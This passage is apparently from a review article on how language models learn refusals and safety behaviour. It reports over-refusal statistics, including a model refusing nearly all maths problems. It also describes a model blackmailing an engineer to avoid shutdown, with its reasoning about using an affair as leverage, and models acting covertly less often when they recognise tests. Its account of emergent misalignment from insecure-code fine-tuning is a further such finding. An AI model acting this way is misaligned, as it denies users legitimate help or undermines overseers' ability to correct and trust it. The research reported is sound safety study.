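Zhao and colleagues' models mostly fit the middle row, while Lin and colleagues' card-game results look more like the last. When face cards took the new values 11, 12 and 13, a Qwen model trained only on answers succeeded 6 percent of the time, and one trained on reasoning succeeded 86 percent of the time, even without varied prompts. With five cards instead of four, the model trained on reasoning succeeded only 26 percent of the time. This drop doesn't show that it lacked a sound search procedure. Five cards allow 430,080 ways to arrange the numbers and operations, compared with 7,680 for four, so even a sound procedure could easily run out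 of space before finding a solution.

The clearest sign that models can learn reusable steps comes from Ren and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on worked solutions to Countdown, a number game much like the card game, in which a player learns to try something, check it and go back. The model's score on the graduate-level science test rose from 44.1 to 53.0 percent, though the game contains no science. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker, gained less. However, training on long maths reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

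Reinforcement learning can strengthen either computation or retrieval. It improved multi-step calculation when the rewards were correct and the problems were new, but brought out stored answers when the rewards were random and the problems were familiar. A model that has learned to reason may also revert to retrieving answers if it has to stop early, as Russin and colleagues' transformers did. If a model retrieves a whole procedure that doesn't fit the problem, the error can be harder to spot than a wrong answer from memory, because every written step may be correct.

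## Are refusals and other safety behaviours retrieved or worked out?

To refuse a harmful request, a language model has to identify it as one to refuse and then write a reply. It can do either part from memory or by working something out. A model might identify "How do I blow up a house?" as a question to refuse because it resembles others the model learned to refuse, or because the model works out what someone could do with the answer. It might then recite a stock apology or write a reply about this particular request. A model that relies on resemblance may also refuse a harmless question such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Kim and Kim (2026) give both questions as examples in *Refuse without Refusal*, and one of the models they trained refused the balloon question.

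Recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate processes inside models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a different direction in the internal state for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that interpretation. A model may therefore refuse a request that it interprets as harmless. *HARC* (2026) reports that training that ties the two directions together makes models safer.

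### Stock refusals

Replies to harmful requests vary much less than other replies. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from two open models to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening began about 1 percent of the replies to ordinary requests, but over 20 percent of the replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

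They then tested whether a model learns such a refusal the same way it learns any other fixed sentence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, with three kinds of target reply to the harmful ones: the same refusal every time, the same unrelated sentence every time, or a safe reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also gave them in reply to harmful requests that were not in its training data. So it had learned to output a particular sentence when a request was harmful, and whether that sentence was a refusal made little difference.

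The replies written for each request never came close to matching their targets, but this is partly because the researchers measured overlap with the exact wording, and there are many good ways to explain why a request is harmful. Another comparison avoids this problem. It measures how strongly each kind of target would change the model's output layer in a single training step:

| Target reply | Loss | Size of the gradient | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
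|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed text | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A high loss means that the model assigns the target a low probability. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the model gave each token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1 percent, compared with 29 percent for a reply written for the request. The fixed refusal therefore requires a large change to the model, while the tailored reply is close to what the model would already write. The figures are rough because they come from only four harmful requests, but the loss for the fixed explanation falls between the other two, which suggests that an explanation helps less if it is the same for every request.

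### How long refusals last

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless requests. They measured how often each model gave a harmful reply to AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests:

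| Model | Fixed refusals, before and after further training | Replies written for the request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on replies tailored to each request were safer throughout than those trained on fixed refusals, but much of that advantage existed before the further training. Only Llama 3 clearly lost less safety with tailored replies. Its harmful replies rose by 26 points, compared with 38 with fixed refusals. In Qwen2.5, the rise was slightly larger with tailored replies. The evidence that tailored replies make safety last longer is therefore weaker than the final scores suggest.

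A test with maths problems gives clearer support. After Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama 3 models further on GSM8K, the model with fixed refusals went from refusing 60.6 percent of AdvBench requests to 16.2 percent. The model with written replies went from 67.7 to 34.2 percent, so it kept about half of its refusals, while the other kept about a quarter. The maths problems did not contradict the refusals, and Varma and colleagues' networks similarly lost a rule after training on narrower data that didn't contradict it.

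Zhang and colleagues think written replies last longer because they are closer to the model's ordinary language and depend on the meaning of the request. A separate test, which used only safe replies, gives some evidence for the first reason. Models trained on the replies to which the original model assigned the highest probability lost less safety than models trained on the least likely ones. But the written refusals were also about four times as long as the fixed ones, and no experiment separates length from the other differences. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many recent systems already explain their refusals and suggest alternatives, so fixed refusals may matter less in them.

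### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier account of weak refusals. It described what Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a refusal. They found that encouraging refusal openings in a model with no safety training could make it look about as safe as a safety-trained model. A model could therefore do well in tests before release even though its safety depended heavily on how its replies began. The memorized wrong sums in Du and colleagues' addition network also depended on how the output began.

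Later work suggests that models can still recognise harm partway through a reply, even though their training mostly taught them to act on it at the start. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states at different points in a reply. At the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, harmful and harmless cases became easier to tell apart as the reply went on.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its fix keeps the safety decision early and replaces the stock opening with a written assessment of the request. Training then mostly changes the model's predictions during this assessment, especially near the decision. Other methods train models to return to a safe reply later in the response. When Zhang and colleagues tried one such method with fixed refusals, it raised the rate of harmful replies straight after training in two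 of their three models.

### A stock reply can make recognition worse

Kim and Kim tested whether the wording of refusals in the training data affects which requests a model refuses. They split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They then fine-tuned four models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, using different parts of the refusals as targets. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

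| Target reply to harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered, on two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

The look-alikes are requests from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of look-alikes the model answered, while it answered only slightly more of the harmful requests. Even moving the statement from the beginning of the reply to the end raised the share of look-alikes answered from 39 to 60 percent.

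If a model is trained to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, it can learn to produce that sentence in response to any feature the requests share, including their vocabulary. It has to process the request more closely if the reply must name what is harmful about it. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in Sokoban, where a model ignored the names of the moves because its training had never required it to use them.

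Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit. Their model with fixed refusals refused 9.2 percent of the safe requests in XSTest and 76 percent of the unsafe ones, while their model with written refusals refused 9.6 and 75.5 percent. But the model with fixed refusals refused so few safe requests that there was little room for improvement. They had also used about nine times as many ordinary requests in training. Fixed refusals probably do the most harm when the model has seen few examples of requests it should answer.

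### Refusing what resembles a harmful request

A refusal trigger is a feature of a request that a model has learned to associate with refusing, whether or not the request is harmful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for triggers in the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One request asked how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts, which left a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then reworded it in three stages, each further from the original. The last version only asked how to obtain documents safely from an office.

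They tested such requests on a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses and on Llama 2, before and after safety training that also included ordinary requests:

| Harmless request | Llama 3 refusals, before and after | Llama 2 refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts removed | 4% → 71% | 22% → 67% |
| Slightly reworded | 3% → 71% | 17% → 66% |
| Some details dropped | 3% → 64% | 15% → 62% |
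| Only the general aim left | 2% → 45% | 3% → 32% |

After training, both models refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful request. Llama 2 already showed some of this pattern before training. Training raised its refusal rate by 45 points for the closest version and 29 for the most distant, a gentler decline than in its refusal rates after training. The most distant versions are also vaguer, which may itself affect how often the models refuse.

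In Llama 2's internal representations, the harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered, which fits the idea that refusals spread by resemblance. But resemblance can't explain every refusal, because the Llama 3 model refused 96 percent of school maths problems after safety training that included about 22,000 ordinary requests. Refusing seems to have become its default reply. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary requests with just 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, the model refused only 1 percent of the maths problems, though it also answered 8.0 percent of the harmful requests on one test, up from 1.4 percent. Evidently, a few hundred harmless requests close to harmful ones can teach a model more about where refusals should stop than thousands of unrelated ones.

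Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how this resemblance works during training. Suppose a model trains on a harmful request *x* with a refusal as its target. For another request *x′*, the change in the probability of refusing is roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly changes in the weights would affect the model's output on the two requests. This is closely related to the influence functions that Ruis and colleagues used to trace answers to training documents. If K is high, teaching the model to refuse one request also teaches it to refuse the other.

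Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful requests with 25 that only looked harmful. For example, a question about eliminating jobs at a company resembles one about "terminating" people the writer dislikes. K stayed high between the two groups throughout training, so refusals of both rose together. The two larger models they trained refused over 90 percent of the harmful requests, but also more than 20 percent of the harmless look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to explain how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent for part of the training. The formula covers only the first token of the reply, which is reasonable if that token largely decides whether a refusal follows.

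To test the explanation, they trained models to separate the two groups internally before the safety training began. The models then refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe, so the similarity probably causes much of the problem. Single words can also have a measurable effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses matched pairs of harmful and neutral words to build a scale of how much each word contributes to refusals.

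Correct and mistaken refusals can also depend on the same weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied the feed-forward weights of a safety-trained model into an otherwise identical model without that training. The second model refused 19 of 30 harmful requests on one test, but also 11 of 30 harmless ones. Copying the attention weights instead led to 5 correct refusals and no mistaken ones. In another pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights led to 21 correct refusals and no mistaken ones, but that comparison included only five harmless requests.

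### One process, two kinds of error

A model that recognises harmful requests by resemblance will make errors in both directions. Suppose it scores each request from 0 to 1 by its similarity to requests it has learned to refuse, and refuses anything above 0.5. These scores are only illustrative:

| Request | Similarity | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and familiar | 0.9 | Refuses | Correct |
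| Harmless, with similar wording | 0.7 | Refuses | Over-refusal |
| Harmful but unfamiliar | 0.4 | Answers | Missed refusal |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | Answers | Correct |

Raising the criterion to 0.8 would prevent the over-refusal but not the missed refusal, and lowering it to 0.3 would do the reverse. No single criterion can fix both, because the harmless request scores higher than the unfamiliar harmful one. The model needs either a better measure of similarity or the ability to work out what the request would lead to. Safety training is also narrower than the training that gives a model its capabilities, so a model may be able to answer many requests that are unlike any it has learned to refuse.

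Guard models, which are separate models that check requests and replies for harmful content, have a related weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used to train guards. In one, half of the 21,286 replies to harmful requests were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard can therefore do well on this data by treating refusal wording as a sign that a reply is safe. The guards trained on it did rely on such wording, as did some guards whose training data is not public.

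Relying on the wording of a refusal is a heuristic, because that wording usually accompanies a safe reply but doesn't make the reply safe. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies, including offers of other help, relied on the wording much less. This is what we'd expect if the training data caused the weakness, though these guards may also have differed from the others in other ways. Feng and colleagues also reduced the resulting errors by about 79 percent by suppressing a small number of attention heads and neurons, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

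### Refusals reach requests that weren't in training

Models refuse harmful requests that they weren't trained on, so refusal isn't memory for individual requests. Lu and colleagues report that when about 5 percent of the training examples are refusals, models typically respond safely to around 95 percent of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' fixed refusals also spread to harmful requests that the model had never seen.

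The spread to new requests doesn't show that the model works out the harm each time. The unrelated sentence spread just as well, so the model must have attached a stored reply to a category it could already recognise. The new requests also came from the same collection as the training requests, so this was an easy test of transfer. Zhang and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless requests with about 99.7 percent accuracy from Llama 3's internal state, even before safety training. But the two kinds of request came from different collections, so the classifier could have relied on differences in topic or style.

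*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested which information the decision to refuse depends on. OLMo-3 7B, a model with public checkpoints, had learned during pretraining to represent moral content. Later training rotated these representations by about 40 degrees but left them otherwise intact. The refusal direction was mostly new, about 81 degrees from its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model.

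Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 matched pairs of requests and copied parts of OLMo-3's moral representation from one request to the other. Copying more of the representation changed the model's moral judgements more, but its tendency to refuse stopped changing once the copied part included a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral representation. The model could evidently make moral distinctions that did not affect its refusals.

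This result may not hold for other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals seemed to draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, relied on a signal for harm, but its reasoning could lead it towards or away from a refusal. Of the four models, it came closest to working a refusal out. Some developers go further and train models to reason about a written policy.

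A model may also settle on refusing before it represents the reason in detail. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests with questions whose answers nobody could know. In six models, refusing either kind shifted the internal state in similar directions (cosines of 0.70 to 0.79). A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy. Signals specific to each kind of refusal became prominent in later layers.

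Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to refusing and then specify why. If so, the reason a model gives may not be what led it to refuse, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added by carrying did not describe the method it had used. But similar directions in the early layers don't show that the model decides there. Its decision could still depend on details of the particular harm that these comparisons missed.

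On this evidence, most refusals in these small open models fall between retrieval and computation. The reply itself is often stored, but the model recognises which requests to refuse using something like a heuristic, which works on many new requests and fails on those whose wording doesn't match their purpose.

### Good moral answers and moral competence

A model can also give a good answer to a moral question without basing it on the right considerations, as Haas and colleagues, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). The training data of language models includes many of the standard moral test questions and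 discussions of the answers, so models may score well by imitating moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains.

They propose testing models on new questions and systematically changing the details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day. A model that relies on resemblance could fail either way, by condemning the surprise party because it involves a lie or by changing its verdict when only the wording changes. The house and balloon examples test refusals in the same way.

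In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same moral questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. A single good answer is therefore poor evidence of competence. But the format can affect answers to any kind of question, so this inconsistency doesn't show that the models lack moral understanding in particular.

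Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that many existing tests highlight the morally relevant details and check only the model's verdict. Their own test also checks whether a model can find those details, weigh them, explain why they matter, combine them into a judgement and notice when it needs more information. This makes it harder to pass by recalling a verdict, though a model could still pass by reproducing a typical way of writing about moral problems that it has learned.

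The argument in *Nature* shows that current tests don't establish moral competence, but it doesn't show that models lack it. Whether they have it also depends on how competence is defined. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models would not qualify if competence required motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which leads to a testable prediction. They expect evidence of competence to be the best guide to whether a model will behave well at scale. If they are right, when two models score the same on familiar moral questions, the one whose answers depend on the relevant details should do better on unfamiliar ones.

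## Does teaching the reasons behind a rule make safe behaviour carry further?

Safety training usually shows a model examples of good behaviour, but examples rarely settle which rule the model should learn. A refusal to help someone break into a filing cabinet fits both a rule against helping thieves and a rule against discussing locks. Developers can try to make the intended rule clear by also teaching the reasons behind it. In most experiments so far, this has made safe behaviour carry over better to new situations. But the benefit has sometimes faded, and models can generalize a harmful lesson as broadly as a good one.

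### Learning a written policy

Earlier training methods used written safety policies only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the policy from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the policy itself:

1. Developers put the relevant part of the policy in a prompt together with a request. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
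2. Another model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor responses.
3. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy.

The result combines retrieval with computation, because the model recalls a stored policy and works out how it applies to the request. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for a payment method that the police can't trace, but writes the request in ROT13, a common cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The encoded text shares no wording with familiar harmful requests, but o1 decoded it, compared it with the policy and refused.

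OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other models of the time both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy contributed.

### Covert actions and the problem of recognised tests

OpenAI tried the method on deception with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for such behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The researchers taught versions of o3 and o4-mini a short policy that prohibited covert actions and required the models to share their reasoning with people and refer unclear cases to them.

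They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. On conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, but OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

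The models also became more likely to recognise that they were in a test. When the researchers edited thoughts about testing out of a model's chain of thought, covert actions increased, and when they added such thoughts, covert actions decreased. Better test recognition alone could therefore lower the measured rate of covert actions. If a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it did before training, then going from failing to recognise 80 percent of tests to failing to recognise 20 percent would cut its measured rate by three quarters, with no improvement in real use.

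Test recognition could explain o3's whole improvement only if the share of tests it failed to recognise shrank to about 3 percent of its former size. That seems unlikely, but recognition could still account for a good part of the improvement. Avoiding this kind of training would not solve the problem, because ordinary reinforcement learning on other skills also made the models more aware of tests.

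### Reasoning about the right thing

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps even when the model has no written policy to learn. Their method, TARS, lightly fine-tunes a small Qwen model on another model's reasoning about 1,000 harmful requests, then trains it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 new requests.

When all of these requests were harmful, the model stopped reasoning and began to refuse harmless requests too. A stock refusal earned full reward on every harmful request, so the model could get that reward without reasoning. Kim and colleagues therefore added harmless requests, including some that only sound harmful, and rewarded the model for answering them well.

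The researchers compared TARS with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, using the same requests and a similar amount of computation, and with reinforcement learning without reasoning. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The TARS-trained model also reasoned for longer about ambiguous requests, and its internal states separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly. These results are evidence that working through each request helps. They are weaker evidence that knowing why a rule exists helps, since the training never taught the model a particular set of reasons.

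A model can also reason correctly from a policy and still miss the danger if the policy focuses on the wrong thing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had learned its policies through deliberative alignment, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one. Its training had centred on the user's apparent intent, and only the blunter request sounded malicious.

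Yuan and colleagues changed the training to judge what the answer would make possible. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiply the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with scores of 0.2 and 1 would earn 0.2, and safe general advice with scores of 0.7 and 1 would earn 0.7. The scoring therefore favours the most useful answer that is still safe.

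To test this, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Across these and other comparisons, the new training also made answers more helpful and the remaining mistakes less severe. We'd expect the improvement on dual-use requests if the other model had been relying on how a request sounded.

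### Explanations compared with demonstrations

Anthropic has compared the two kinds of training more directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which an AI system can serve its goals by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of responses and measured how often it then took the unethical option in three such tests:

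| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

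The second and third rows both show an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test, but the responses that explained why it resisted worked far better. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the explanations, because the researchers produced the better responses by telling the model to value openness and leave final decisions to people. Those responses may therefore also have expressed better values.

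The last row is the best evidence that the lesson carried further, because the model only discusses a user's dilemma in the advice dataset but has to act itself in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As part of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 percent.

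Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a broader automated assessment, so it made the problem harder to detect without fixing much of it. The model trained on advice did best in the broader assessment.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the demonstrations the same and changing only the reasons. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about values. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, from the same demonstrations. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

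They applied the same approach to scenarios in which a company plans to replace an AI agent. The documents explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. After training on these documents and fine-tuning on simple conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. With fine-tuning in the style of deliberative alignment and no documents, the rates were 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, however, both methods brought the rate close to zero on Qwen3-32B.

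Li and colleagues wrote three policies with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another also explained them, and the third split them into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

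### When the effect fades

Training on documents about good behaviour doesn't always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on documents about systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

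The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on such documents behaved about equally well, although on one test the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. In agent tests, all three copies did about the same on average.

These documents did include the AI systems' reasons for their choices, so giving reasons is evidently not enough. Li and colleagues also found that their documents and the fine-tuning worked much better together than either did alone. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but their training environments were aimed at harmlessness. Without later training that uses the reasons, a model may learn them as facts about AI systems in stories rather than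 as a guide to its own behaviour.

A model can also keep some of its old behaviour after learning the new reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six smaller models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe replies. When the researchers sampled eight replies per request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had received an unsafe reply.

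When a model gave an unsafe reply, its internal state was closer to that of the original model before safety training. To choose the safest of the eight replies, Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three tests, but it somewhat lowered performance on mathematics and general knowledge. The safety training had apparently added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one, so each reply depended partly on which one the model used.

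### Guards that read the policy

A guard model can receive the policy in its input, so developers can change a rule without retraining the guard. But the guard still has to understand unfamiliar policies and record types. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, most of them in several forms, such as a single request, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. They then made a second version with extra training data based on the policies from the PolicyGuardBench benchmark.

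The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many unsafe cases a guard catches with how many of its alarms are correct:

| Benchmark | Original guard | Trained on several forms | With policy data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| ATBench | 9.8 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |

The policy data helped on the benchmark whose policies it came from and did almost nothing elsewhere, even on DynaBench, which also tests whether the guard can apply a written policy. Showing the guard the same case in several forms helped far more. The policy data seems mostly to have made the guard familiar with one family of rules. But it taught those rules without the kind of explanation that Li and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that teaching reasons would fail in the same way.

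Organisations have many policies, and a guard that applies the wrong one may give the wrong verdict, however carefully it applies it. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to choose the right policy as well as apply it. The guard reads short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of those that seem relevant, and then judges the agent's behaviour. During training, the researchers shuffled the policies, changed their labels and added decoys so that the guard couldn't succeed by remembering where the right policy usually appeared.

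Reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct policy selection from about 94.4 to 98.5 percent. The guard also began to select more policies, 3.2 on average instead of 1.9, and a selection counted as correct if it included the right policy. Part of the gain may therefore come from these larger selections, although the guard chose decoys less than 1 percent of the time. Training without policy selection lowered the average F1 score across six benchmarks from 88.2 to 85.8, so learning to select policies helped modestly.

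### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Broad generalization is safe only if the model has learned the right thing. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers 20 percent of the time to eight ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. The newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, gave such answers about 50 percent of the time.

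Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found little sign of it after three other kinds of training:

- The same kind of training with secure code.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests.
- Training on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

The last of these resembles the cheese experiment. The code was the same, but the request included an innocent reason for it, and the broad change did not appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that models generalize from the intention the examples seem to show. When an assistant slips flaws into code for someone who doesn't expect them, the simplest explanation is that the assistant is malicious.

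The effect doesn't require code or openly harmful text. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its answers often included numbers such as 666. A new model trained on these sequences, without the instructions, also gave misaligned answers. It did so most often when the questions had the same format as the training data, so the broad lesson was still partly tied to familiar inputs. Safety training can't be the cause, because the effect also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining.

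Later studies that Betley and colleagues review suggest how this happens inside the model. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens several internal features, including one that represents a toxic character and also becomes active on unrelated questions. Suppressing such features reduces the misalignment. If many kinds of bad behaviour share these features, training that strengthens them for one kind will also affect the others.

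Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about follow-up research, gives two reasons why training doesn't produce a model that is malicious only when it writes code. The broad solution, being malicious in general, reaches a lower training loss than the narrow one and is less sensitive to small disturbances. The narrow solution also has to include a condition about when to misbehave, and training on a dataset containing only insecure code doesn't reward learning one. Varma and colleagues found a preference for efficient rules with correct addition, and the same preference could favour a harmful rule.

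The effect also depends on how narrow the data is. In one later study, it appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that worked well in training but isn't the one its developers intended. Betley and colleagues distinguish it from emergent misalignment, which produces many kinds of harmful behaviour with no particular goal.

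The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and reaching the end had both earned the full reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to "reach the end".

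Compare it with two imaginary learners, one that has memorized its moves for each training level and one that has learned the intended goal:

| What the learner has | Familiar level | New level, coin at the end | New level, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized moves | Gets the coin | Hits an obstacle | Hits an obstacle |
| Skill, with the end of the level as its goal | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Misses the coin and reaches the end |
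| Skill, with the coin as its goal | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

Testing an agent on new levels reveals whether it memorized its moves, but doesn't reveal whether it learned the wrong goal unless the coin has moved too. An ordinary transfer test can therefore show that a system computes its moves without showing which goal it learned.

Safety training can fail in both ways. A model that refuses requests because they resemble ones it was trained to refuse may comply with an unfamiliar harmful request, while one that reasons well towards the wrong goal may take harmful steps that nobody asked for. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, a model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that it would be shut down. It reasoned that it could not serve those interests once shut down, so it should use a man's affair as leverage to stop the shutdown, and it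 noted that this could count as blackmail.

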